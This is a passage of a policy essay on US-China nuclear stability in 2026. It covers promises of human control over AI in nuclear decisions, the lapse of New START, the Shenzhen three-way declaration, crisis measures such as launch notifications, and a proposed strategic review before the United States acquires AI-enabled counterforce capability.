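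That is some evidence against the simplest version of the fear described earlier, in which a vulnerable country strikes first. But it supports the worry that such a country will loosen control of its weapons. It also suggests that an American president who trusted AI-enabled counterforce too much could be a bigger problem than a frightened Chinese leader.

Neither kind of game can show what a US president or Xi would do. The human players were not heads of state, and they knew nobody would die. The models were imitating leaders that a researcher had described to them. More importantly, the language models played the leader in these games, but a real government would probably use one to brief the leader. A better test would give experienced officials an AI adviser that is usually right, have it make one serious error, and count how many officials notice.

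### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The American policy is older than the bilateral promises and covers more. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" seems to extend the rule to warning and advice. According to Saalman, the Trump administration published no review of its own in 2025 and had not explicitly overturned this policy. The current review, which the Pentagon does not plan to publish, could still change it.

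In 2023, members of Congress from both parties proposed a similar rule in bills that would have banned federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control", but Congress did not pass them. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 does call for keeping a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers.

China told the United Nations in 2021 that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, but did not say which systems it meant. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 but issued no joint statement, reportedly in part because Washington wanted to discuss managing competition responsibly and Beijing wanted relief from American limits on technology.

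That November, President Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the official US summary of their meeting. A year later, China's white paper on arms control went back to the general phrase about "relevant weapons systems". Those surely include nuclear weapons, so the change is not necessarily a retreat, but Beijing passed up an obvious chance to repeat the specific promise in its own document.

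China has also declined to endorse a 2024 declaration, the Blueprint for Action, in which 63 countries backed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Washington has been inconsistent as well. Shanahan notes that an early draft of the State Department's own declaration on military AI included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

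The two governments discussed AI again in 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits Trump's visit to Beijing in May with making the discussion more pragmatic. After Xi visited Washington in September, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

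*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the White House described the channel differently, as a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits with a follow-up exchange in November. Diplomats can hold a dialogue through scheduled meetings, but a channel for incidents needs staff on duty at all hours who know what they may say. Xi's public remarks were more general still. He wanted the development of AI to be "always under human control", but ABC News does not quote him on nuclear weapons.

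Horowitz has proposed a more concrete measure, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 American-Soviet deal that set rules for naval encounters. Countries would share information about these systems and tell each other about accidents. This could help because it is very hard to persuade a rival that an action taken by software was a mistake. The agreement would work best in peacetime, and each side would worry about revealing how good its systems were.

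On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI in Shenzhen. He counted it among the main achievements of the trip, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". "SI", short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

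The reported understanding between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI would cover far more than nuclear weapons. But the reports rest on a television interview with an official who does not run the military, not on an agreed text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

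### What a promise about launch leaves open

The United States could meet the literal terms of its November 2024 promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, yet still launch a strike because of software errors. Suppose one program wrongly reports incoming missiles, a second summarises the intelligence but omits the evidence against an attack, and a third ranks a large strike first among the president's options. The president reads all this in four minutes and orders the strike.

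Shanahan thinks this indirect influence is a harder problem than automated launch, which is easy to understand and forbid. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more networks feed into them. A small error in one could spread through others, and leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading.

The key terms are undefined too. The United States uses the term "human control" for nuclear weapons but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional ones, because nobody supervises a guided missile all the way to its target. It is unclear which standard applies to a weapon that can carry either kind of warhead. Under Bessent's wording, a general who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute would count as human involvement. The wording might also treat an air defence system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for a person as taking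 a "major military action", although no navy would give up such a system.

A promise of "human control" doesn't specify how many humans must be involved, either. AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian rulers are especially unlikely to give the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine, but Horowitz worries that rulers who distrust their officers will favor machines because machines obey. Both could be right, since a ruler could keep the decision and replace everyone below with machines. A human would still be in control, but nobody would be left to question a mistaken order.

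Neither country could check whether the other was honoring its promise to keep humans in control. Whether an officer treats software as advice or always obeys it depends mostly on habit, so even full access to the code would not show which was happening. An inspector would have to watch the officers at work, which neither military would allow.

Some people dismiss the promises because of these gaps. AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have considered giving AI the power to launch nuclear weapons. This is probably true of both men, but governments that fear losing their ability to retaliate have considered measures close to that. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because of this fear, although most accounts suggest that even Perimeter passed the final decision to human commanders. Teams in Schneider's war game were also tempted by automation when their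 networks were vulnerable.

A promise made before either country wants an automatic trigger can still be useful, because a Chinese or American officer who later proposed one would have to explain why the country should break its leader's word. Horowitz thinks a shared rule, even an informal one, could make it less likely that a software error leads to nuclear war. But he adds that countries unsure they could carry out a second strike may be the least willing to accept it. Shanahan defends the 2024 statement as a first step that later talks could build on.

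His most practical proposal is for American officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which includes language models, in assessments that support nuclear planning. Either government could adopt this rule without talks with the other. It would not stop a model from being wrong, but a president who knew that software had written a summary could ask to see what it had left out.

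## What the end of nuclear limits changes, and whether three-way talks can help

Until February 2026, the New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. For about half the time it was in force, each country's inspectors visited the other's missile bases. China was never a party to it. President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, and New START is the best guide to what such an agreement could limit and check.

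### What New START limited and revealed

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and left out shorter-range weapons and warheads in storage. The United States could therefore comply even though SIPRI estimates that it has 1,770 deployed warheads. About 300 of those are at bomber bases and 100 are in Europe, so only about 1,370 are on long-range missiles.

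Each country could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, including up to ten at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. Technicians covered its warheads to hide the design, but the inspectors could count the shapes under the covers. If Russia had overloaded one missile in five, ten random checks would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one.

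Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers. Between exchanges, they notified each other when they moved, built or scrapped one, and they had sent more than 25,000 of these notices by early 2023. They also promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. The lists gave the home base of a Russian mobile launcher but not its hiding place in the field, so Russia could reveal how many launchers it had without making them much easier to hit.

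Most of this stopped long before the treaty expired. The two countries suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, so American inspectors had not visited a Russian missile base for almost six years when the caps ended. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, though his government said it would keep to the limits. Washington stopped sharing most of its data that year.

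Now that their treaty has ended, the United States and Russia can load stored warheads onto missiles that have room for them, and satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. Acton estimated that the United States could add about 1,000 warheads fairly soon. That would be enough to aim two at each of China's 368 silos and have over 250 left. Chinese planners therefore have a new reason to worry, even though the treaty never applied to China.

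Extra warheads can also make a missile a better target. A Minuteman III carries one warhead but has room for three. An attacker who aims two warheads at each silo now uses two to destroy one. If each missile carried three, the same two would destroy three, and an American president would lose more by waiting to confirm an alarm. This is a reason to load extra warheads on submarines first, though not a reason to expect an attack, since American submarines would still survive one.

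### How the limits lapsed

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year if Washington did the same. He did not offer to resume inspections, and he warned that American plans for space-based interceptors could upset the arrangement. Trump said the next month that it sounded like a good idea. According to Newswav's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues*, he then failed to respond to it, but Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned it down. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

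An extra year of limits without inspections would have helped only a little, mainly by giving both governments a reason to put off adding warheads while they talked. Each side could still have added them without the other knowing.

The United States and Russia had few other talks to fall back on. Under President Biden, American and Russian officials met three times for a strategic stability dialogue, which Washington broke off after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia now wants to restart discussions on strategic stability, but its condition for further progress on nuclear risks is a change in American support for Ukraine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026).

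### American and Chinese contacts since 2023

American and Chinese officials last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

Contacts resumed quietly in 2026, partly over an American accusation that China had set off a small nuclear explosion in June 2020. The alleged yield was 10 tons, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's, but such a test would violate the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which the countries concerned understand to forbid explosions of any yield. Kimball describes these exchanges in *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), an Arms Control Association report. American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* in September that they had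 been discussing the alleged test and China's growing arsenal with Beijing. In October CNN reported that Washington had considered having the two countries visit each other's test sites, and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. In comments to the association, senior Chinese officials denied making such a proposal.

Visits to test sites would be useful no matter who suggested them. Distant seismic stations have trouble telling a 10-ton explosion from a mining blast or a tiny earthquake, but instruments close to the tunnels could do much better. On-site monitoring would reveal little now about June 2020, though it could keep future suspicions from becoming a reason to resume testing.

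On 8 October a senior American arms control official, Christopher Yeaw, repeated the accusation against China at a public event at the United Nations, in a presentation that several diplomats called "confrontational". The same week, officials from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France met privately as part of the P5 process, the occasional talks on nuclear policy they have held since 2010. None of the five has described the outcome.

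### The Shenzhen declaration

After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced that Trump wanted three-way arms control talks (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026). On 13 November a spokeswoman confirmed that Trump would raise nuclear reductions with Xi and Putin the following week (Hunnicutt and Ward, 2026, *Trump to raise nuclear-arms cuts with Putin, Xi on Thursday*).

The three leaders met for about 80 minutes in Shenzhen, in southern China, on 19 November and issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three points concern United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders repeated an old formula, "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread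 of nuclear weapons. They set no date for the dialogue, named no officials to lead it and did not mention nuclear limits.

On its own, the sentence about nuclear war is a poor guide to what governments will do next. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed it in 1985, two years before they signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. The five powers repeated it in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. In the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), the five also went further than the new text, affirming that nuclear weapons should serve only to defend, deter and prevent war, and looking forward to progress on disarmament.

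The Shenzhen declaration opens by committing the three leaders to "strategic stability" without defining the term. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the South China Morning Post. Chinese leaders use the term much more broadly than Americans do, so both governments could agree to it and expect different things.

Meduza's *Xi Jinping calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that Xi called nuclear weapons a "Sword of Damocles" and wanted them abolished. Beijing has said this for decades. More notably, he did not repeat China's usual condition that it will not join arms control until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts.

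China may still be setting the condition in private. Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would cut his own arsenal "by 2,000 weapons". This is his version of the conversation, and he has described others loosely, but the number is consistent with what he told Reuters later that day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says … a deal limiting nuclear weapons will be hard* (2026), he said it was very hard for a country with 4,000 weapons to give up half.

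If the request was real, it would be an improvement, because negotiators can bargain over a number more easily than over a demand for "deep cuts". A cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with 1,700 usable warheads, still nearly three times China's 620. If China let Washington count the 1,342 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, two-thirds of the cut would come from weapons the United States has already decided to scrap. Trump also told Fox that a country needs only about ten, which is close to what McGeorge Bundy wrote in 1969. But he repeatedly said that cuts would be hard, and by the next day he was casting doubt on whether Washington would make any, according to *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision* (Abdalla, 2026).

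Kimball called the declaration "useful but woefully insufficient", noting that the three countries already discuss nuclear risks in the P5 process, without tangible results. The criticism is fair, but a dialogue personally ordered by the leaders might still achieve more than the infrequent P5 meetings, which no head of state has ever attended. It can do so only if the leaders direct officials to start it.

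So far they don't seem to have done so. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, promised working-level coordination, while Putin admitted that the declaration set no ambitious goals. On 20 November Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, told RIA Novosti (2026) that the meeting could be a starting point, but he saw no grounds to expect formal talks with Washington alone or among all three countries. Five days later Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that diplomats would keep working on the subjects raised in Shenzhen, but nobody had scheduled three-way consultations on nuclear risks (Life.ru, 2026).

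### Why limits for three countries don't add up

American and Russian negotiators could agree on equal numbers because each country had one main rival to match, but matching may be impossible with three countries.

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the sizes of the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals. If Washington insists on matching the other two combined, then *a* = *b* + *c*. If Moscow insists on the same, then *b* = *a* + *c*. Putting the second equation into the first gives *a* = *a* + 2*c*, so both demands can be met only if *c* is zero, meaning China has no nuclear weapons.

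Suppose the United States and Russia each tried to match the other's arsenal plus China's. Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads and China 620, so the United States would need 5,020. Russia would then need 5,640, and the United States 6,260. The targets would keep rising by 620 warheads at a time, even if China never built another.

Russia and China are partners, so Moscow may not feel it has to match China's warheads. But Russian officials say that any talks that include China must also include Britain and France, America's nuclear-armed allies, which have roughly 500 warheads between them. If Moscow wants as many warheads as all three Western powers combined, and Washington still wants as many as Russia and China combined, then each would need more than the other, which is impossible unless China, Britain and France all disarm.

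The algebra rules out only these particular demands. A government that wanted only enough surviving warheads to retaliate would not need to match anyone. The demand to match two rivals combined comes largely from the policy of targeting their weapons to limit the damage they could do, so an American president who gave up that policy would have much more room to negotiate. Russia would also have to drop its own version of the demand.

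Even then, the three countries would have to agree on a ratio. An equal limit at New START's level would let China go from about 34 deployed warheads to 1,550. An equal limit at China's level would require the United States to give up more than 3,000 usable warheads and Russia nearly 3,800. The obvious compromise is unequal limits, like those of 1922, when the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in a ratio of roughly 5:5:3. Japan accepted the lower number for over a decade, but many of its officers resented it, and in 1934 its government announced that it was leaving the treaty. If Zhao is right that Xi wants a large arsenal partly for status, it would be hard to get Beijing to accept a treaty that fixed China in third place.

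Kimball wants all five powers to freeze the size of their forces and stop adding warheads to existing missiles and bombers. That would avoid the ratio problem by keeping every country's forces at their current size, but the effect on China would depend on what is frozen. A freeze on launchers would let China fill the silos it has already built, while a freeze on loaded warheads could leave many of them empty, though nobody outside China knows how many.

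Missile defence is another obstacle, because China's cheapest response to American defences is to build more missiles, which a cap would forbid. In May 2026 Xi and Putin jointly warned that Golden Dome, Trump's missile defence project, would have "serious negative consequences for international security". American and Soviet leaders faced the same problem in 1972 and limited missile defences alongside missiles. New START acknowledged the connection in its preamble but did not cap interceptors. China is unlikely to accept a cap on its missiles without limits on missile defence like those the Soviet Union got. Trump is unlikely to agree to such limits because he has promised to finish Golden Dome.

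Russia has its own reasons to wait. Ryabkov told Kommersant (2026) that it would be rash to define stability only in terms of nuclear weapons, because new kinds of weapons are appearing. Two days before the summit, RIA Novosti quoted Putin's spokesman as saying that Russia understood Beijing's position on arms control, so Moscow will probably not push China to join. Any treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, where the Democratic leader, Charles Schumer, called the summit "a historic embarrassment".

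### Which measures would prevent an accident

Governments can reduce the risk of accidental war without limiting any weapons, and some limits would do little about it. These are the main options for the United States and China:

| Measure | Danger it addresses | What exists now | How a rival could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch notifications | Mistaking a missile test for an attack | No bilateral agreement | Satellites detect the launch |
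| Hotlines | Misreading an accident or a military move | Links between leaders and between defence officials | Regular test calls |
| Data exchange | Overestimating the other arsenal | No agreement | Satellites and inspections |
| Warhead limits | Building up in fear of a rival | No agreement | Inspectors count warheads |
| Limits on tracking | Early dispersal and fast launch | No agreement | Count satellites and patrols, but not software |
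| Limits on interceptors | Fast launch and more missiles | No agreement | Count silos and satellites, but not software |

Launch notification is probably the easiest step. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests and to identify the launch and impact areas. Russia and China have a similar agreement, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests that Washington and Beijing sign one too. China showed that it can give such notice in September 2024, when it gave the United States some warning before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific.

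The notice also has to reach the radar crews. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message did not get to the radar crews, who reported a possible missile from a submarine. The alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. It soon became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and accounts differ on how seriously Yeltsin took the alert.

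Launch notifications cannot prevent false alarms that have nothing to do with a launch. A training scenario caused the 1979 alarm and sunlight caused the 1983 one, so notification would have prevented neither. In the illustrative warning system described earlier, the chance of a false alarm during a 30-day crisis was about 3%. If misread tests caused half of the false alarms, perfect notification would cut that to about 1.5%. This is a real gain for very little effort, but governments would still need a second sensor and time to consult it.

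A hotline can deal with a wider range of mistakes, because the caller can explain what went wrong, but it works only if the other side answers. In August 2022 China cut off several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China restored the military channels after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. It has tended to withhold contact to show anger, so it may not answer when a crisis begins. Some Chinese experts also fear that reliable crisis channels would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China.

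A promise to keep one narrow channel open whatever else happens would therefore be more useful than another phone line. Officials could limit the channel to accidents, such as a missile launched by mistake, so that Beijing could keep using it without appearing to forgive anything.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative also wants each country to review its own nuclear systems regularly for ways in which AI, hacking or faulty parts could cause a disaster. Neither side could check the other's review, but that would hardly matter. Finding a fault in the American warning network makes the United States safer whether or not China believes the review took place, and the same is true in reverse. These reviews are therefore one of the few measures that would survive a complete breakdown in relations.

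Data exchanges and warhead limits work more slowly. If China declared how many missiles were in its new silos and let inspectors check, American planners would have less reason to assume that every silo was full and to aim two warheads at each. That could slow the buildup on both sides. It would be much less help to a leader with ten minutes to judge an alarm, and if Li and Wu are right, it would not ease Chinese fears about sensors either.

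### When the capability is software

Limits on tracking and interceptors would most directly address the fear that makes China disperse its launchers or prepare to fire quickly, but they are also the hardest to verify. New START inspectors could count warheads because a warhead is a physical object in one place. A program that recognises missile trucks can run on thousands of computers, and an engineer can copy it in minutes. If Washington let Chinese inspectors examine one version, they would learn nothing about the others. Software built for an accepted use, such as finding tanks, could probably also be trained to find launchers.

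The hardware such software needs is easier to count. Satellites follow predictable orbits, and other countries track them with radar and telescopes. A treaty could cap the number of radar satellites. It could also keep submarine-hunting forces out of agreed waters, as some arms control experts proposed during the Cold War. For China, the obvious choice would be the Bohai Sea.

But governments also need satellites to check treaties. They could agree to limit how often satellites take images, since counting silos requires one every few weeks, while following a mobile launcher requires one every few minutes. Such a limit would be difficult to enforce because the American military uses the same satellites to watch conventional forces, and commercial companies sell images to anyone. Chinese experts could work out when each satellite passed overhead, but not which images an American program had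 searched for launchers.

Interceptors in space are a better candidate for a limit. By the Congressional Budget Office's ratio, a defence against 50 missiles would need about 39,000 interceptors, which is too many to hide. Inspectors might have to examine some satellites before launch to tell interceptors from communications satellites, and companies would resist that. Software updates could still make each interceptor more effective. But a cap would give China some protection even against software it could not see, because an attacker would probably need interceptors to stop the missiles that its tracking missed. The difficulty is political, since Washington wants to build the interceptors.

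### Whether treaties held back only Washington

Sceptics in the United States think that limits have already been a bad deal. From 2011 the country accepted a cap on its deployed warheads, while China's stockpile grew from the 200s to about 620. Russia stopped inspections but still benefited from American restraint. The sceptics argue that the United States should build what it needs to deter both countries, and that China will negotiate when it has something to lose. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that officials in Washington attribute the treaty's end to their wish to include China.

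The record of those years supports only part of this. The United States chose to deploy fewer warheads than the treaty allowed. Its last public declaration, in 2023, listed 1,419, which was 131 below the limit. Russia declared 1,549 in September 2022, one below the limit, so the cap may well have held back Russia more than the United States. The treaty also allowed both countries to replace their old missiles, submarines and bombers, and the delays to America's new weapons come from cost and engineering.

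The sceptics' argument about the future is stronger. If planners insist on targeting every Chinese silo, 131 spare warheads would have been too few, and New START would have forced them to choose between Chinese and Russian targets. That is a reason to abandon limits only if the United States needs to target those silos, which is the subject of the older debate about damage limitation.

Leaving the treaty also freed Russia to expand its arsenal. If the United States and Russia each add 1,000 warheads, the United States gains on China but not on Russia, and it no longer has inspectors to check what Russia has done. An American buildup could plausibly bring China to negotiate, since Soviet leaders agreed to cuts in the 1980s after an American buildup. But Gorbachev had a failing economy and wanted to spend less on weapons. Xi has far more industry to draw on, and so far he has responded to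 American pressure by building more weapons.

None of these objections applies to launch notifications or a crisis line. Neither measure would require the United States to give up any warheads or China to reveal where its missiles are, and the two governments could agree to both without waiting for Russia.

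## The case for a strategic review before acquiring AI-enabled counterforce

A crisis line and advance notice of missile tests would make some accidents less likely, but they would do nothing about the tools that China fears. The United States is buying some of those tools without having publicly decided whether it wants to threaten China's ability to retaliate. One proposal is for leaders to make that decision in a strategic review of AI-enabled counterforce, meaning the use of AI to do much of the work of finding, tracking or disabling a rival's nuclear forces. The review would take place before military programmes delivered the capability, and leaders might well conclude that they want it.

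### Who has asked for something like it

Nobody prominent seems to have called for exactly this review, though several writers have asked for parts of it. Acton comes closest, writing that the "first-order question" for the United States is whether its targeting policy "best serves U.S. interests", not whether the policy requires more weapons. He was writing about nuclear targeting in general, not AI, and had already decided that the policy does not best serve those interests.

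Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, wants Washington and Beijing to assess "the costs and consequences of their own policy choices more rigorously". Zhao thinks that misperception increasingly drives their nuclear competition and that neither government fully intends the direction it is taking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists the erosion of an assured second strike among the hazards officials should assess. But it deals with AI inside the American command system, and most of the tools that worry China are outside that system.

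Lalwani and Winter-Levy recommend a narrower review. On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani called for "rigorous reviews of nuclear systems" to find weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, especially through hacking. Such a review would examine a country's own nuclear forces and produce a list of repairs that hardly anyone would oppose. The United States could make every repair and still build software that leads China to put its missiles on higher alert. A strategic review would be much harder to arrange because it would question capabilities that some officials want.

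The Pentagon's current nuclear strategy review may be too narrow to serve as the strategic review of AI-enabled counterforce. Colby reportedly wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation, but a change in nuclear targeting would not stop the armed services from buying sensors and software for conventional war. China could watch the satellites being launched, but would have only Washington's word that nuclear planners were no longer interested in the data those satellites collected.

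### Four claims behind the proposal

The argument for deciding early has four premises:

1. A country can acquire the means to threaten a rival's nuclear forces without choosing to, through tools it buys for conventional war.
2. The rival responds to what those tools could do, whatever their purpose.
3. That response makes accidental war more likely.
4. Once a country has the capability, it cannot easily give it up in a way that the rival would believe.

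There is good evidence that conventional programmes could produce AI-enabled counterforce as a by-product. An article on the website China-US Focus describes how the US and Chinese militaries are both exploring software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders assign weapons across a theatre of war. Software that can track trucks carrying conventional missiles needs few changes to track trucks carrying nuclear ones.

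Officials might miss the combined effect of separate counterforce programmes. Suppose that destroying a mobile launcher takes four steps: detecting it, identifying it, tracking it and hitting it in time. If each step independently works 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 13% of the time (0.6^4). If four separate programmes then raise one step each to 90%, the attack succeeds 66% of the time. Yet an official in any of the four offices could truthfully report that their programme alone would raise the success rate only from 13% to 19%. If Congress and the Pentagon examine the programmes one at a time, nobody is responsible for assessing their combined effect.

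Beijing does care about American intentions, but it infers them from American military equipment. In its 2025 white paper, China accuses Washington of "blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense on purpose", as the Arms Control Association notes. Zhao adds that Chinese experts also draw conclusions from American scholars' debates about whether the United States could disarm a rival, so even talk about a capability can cause alarm.

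Chinese military writing also suggests that China would respond by preparing to launch faster. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* notes that a 2015 Chinese defence white paper linked faster warning and response to the survival of the country's nuclear force. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military text, treats keeping land-based missiles on high alert as a prerequisite for developing the force further. If Zhao is right that politics drives the size of the arsenal, American restraint might not reduce the number of Chinese warheads, but it could still affect how quickly China is prepared to fire them, which matters more for accidents.

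The last premise, about reversal, has the clearest historical support.

### Several warheads on one missile

In 1970 the United States began deploying the Minuteman III with three warheads, each able to hit a different target. A main purpose of these multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) was to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. American and Soviet negotiators had already started strategic arms limitation talks, and in April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to stop deploying more strategic weapons.

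American officials studied whether they could verify a ban on MIRVs, but the military, which had begun flight-testing them in 1968, kept testing during the study. Each government then proposed a ban that the other was almost certain to refuse. The American proposal required inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet proposal would have stopped production and deployment but allowed tests, which the Soviet Union still needed and the United States had nearly finished. In 1972 the two countries strictly limited missile defences, which removed much of the original reason for MIRVs, but the United States kept them.

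The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. It eventually had 308 SS-18s, its largest missiles, which could carry ten warheads each. That was enough for about three warheads against each of the 1,000 American Minuteman silos, and by the end of the decade American politicians were warning that a Soviet first strike could destroy the whole Minuteman force. Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser when the United States began deploying MIRVs, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully. The United States did not finish returning its Minuteman missiles to one warhead each until 2014.

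This history is good evidence that a military advantage can become a vulnerability within a decade and take more than forty years to undo. It is weaker evidence that a review would have prevented the problem. Officials knew the arguments at the time, and the Soviet Union might have built its MIRVs anyway. The timing of a study seems to have mattered more than the lack of one. Each country could have checked a ban on flight tests from a distance with radar, but once the tests were over, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried.

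A rival may never be able to observe tracking software being developed, because an engineer can test it on stored satellite images in an ordinary office. This makes an early American decision more important, because Washington could not count on a later treaty to correct a mistake.

### Impact statements and fail-safe reviews

In 1975, the year after Kissinger expressed his regret, Congress tried to make such thinking routine. It required government agencies seeking money for nuclear weapons and other large military programmes to submit arms control impact statements, which analysed how the programmes would affect arms control. The first statements, in 1976, were so thin that members of Congress complained. Later ones were longer and more informative, but no major weapon is known to have been cancelled because of one, and Congress dropped the requirement in the 1990s.

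The way the process was designed explains much of this. The department that wanted the weapon had a large part in writing the statement, which accompanied a budget request the president had already approved. An official who raised a serious problem at that stage would have been arguing against the president's budget.

Fail-safe reviews have a better record. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In the early 1990s, a commission under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick carried out one for the Pentagon. The review reportedly led the Navy to keep a key needed to fire submarine missiles in a safe that the crew can open only with a combination sent with the launch order.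 Congress ordered another review in the defence act for fiscal year 2022, but the government has published little about the findings.

In her Nuclear Threat Initiative article, Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind the older reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She also points out that AI is entering intelligence analysis and targeting as well as command systems, so a fail-safe review could uncover some of the facts a strategic review would need.

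The Kirkpatrick commission had an easier task, however, because a lock on a submarine's launch key does not take a weapon away from anyone. A strategic review could end with the Air Force losing a satellite programme, so it would probably meet the kind of resistance that made the impact statements so weak.

### What leaders would have to answer

Leaders would first need to decide whether they want the capability to limit damage in a nuclear war, coerce China in a crisis or win a conventional war. These purposes have different requirements. Software that ignores China's intercontinental missiles may be enough for leaders who want only to win a conventional war, but those who want to limit damage need software that covers those missiles above all.

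The purpose of the capability also determines how much China should know about it. In Pimpale's example of a secret buildup, the attacker disguises nuclear weapons in orbit as a network of space data centres. Secrecy delays countermeasures, but a single spy could expose the plan, and a hidden capability benefits the attacker only if they start the war. Supporters of damage limitation want it partly to make American promises to allies more believable, which a secret capability cannot do. A review should require supporters who want both secrecy and reassurance for allies to choose one.

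Even if Washington tried to keep the software secret, China might learn of it from a contract notice, a company's advertising, a leak or an unexpected run of American successes early in a war. Finding out during a war would probably be the most dangerous, because Chinese leaders would have to guess how much else the software had found. A review should therefore compare the dangers of telling Beijing something about it in peacetime and letting it find out in wartime.

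A forecast of China's response should be quantitative. Suppose an American strike could destroy 80% of China's 620 warheads, leaving 124, and better tracking would raise that to 90%, leaving 62. China could restore the 124 survivors by doubling its arsenal to 1,240. The United States would then face as many surviving warheads as before, and China would have twice as many to keep safe from accidents and unauthorised use. If American officials think China would not or could not do this, they should record why, and what they expect to observe instead, so that their successors can check the forecast.

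The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* suggests using AI to model how Chinese leaders might react to American strike options. It warns that conventional strikes on strategic targets may appeal to planners but could provoke nuclear retaliation. Such a model could help planners find reactions they had overlooked. The model's probability estimates would deserve little trust, though, because nobody has data on how Chinese leaders behave when they think their nuclear weapons are under attack.

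Detecting false confidence in the tracking software may be the hardest part of the review, since nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. The military could at least have its own crews hide launchers and reward them for fooling the software. But as with false alarms, it takes many trials to show that failures are rare. To demonstrate the 99.9% reliability that an attacker would want against 100 weapons, the software would have to find about 3,000 hidden launchers in a row. Even then, the military would have tested it only against American methods of hiding launchers. Reviewers could require every briefing on the software to include how many trials it had passed and who had tried to fool it.

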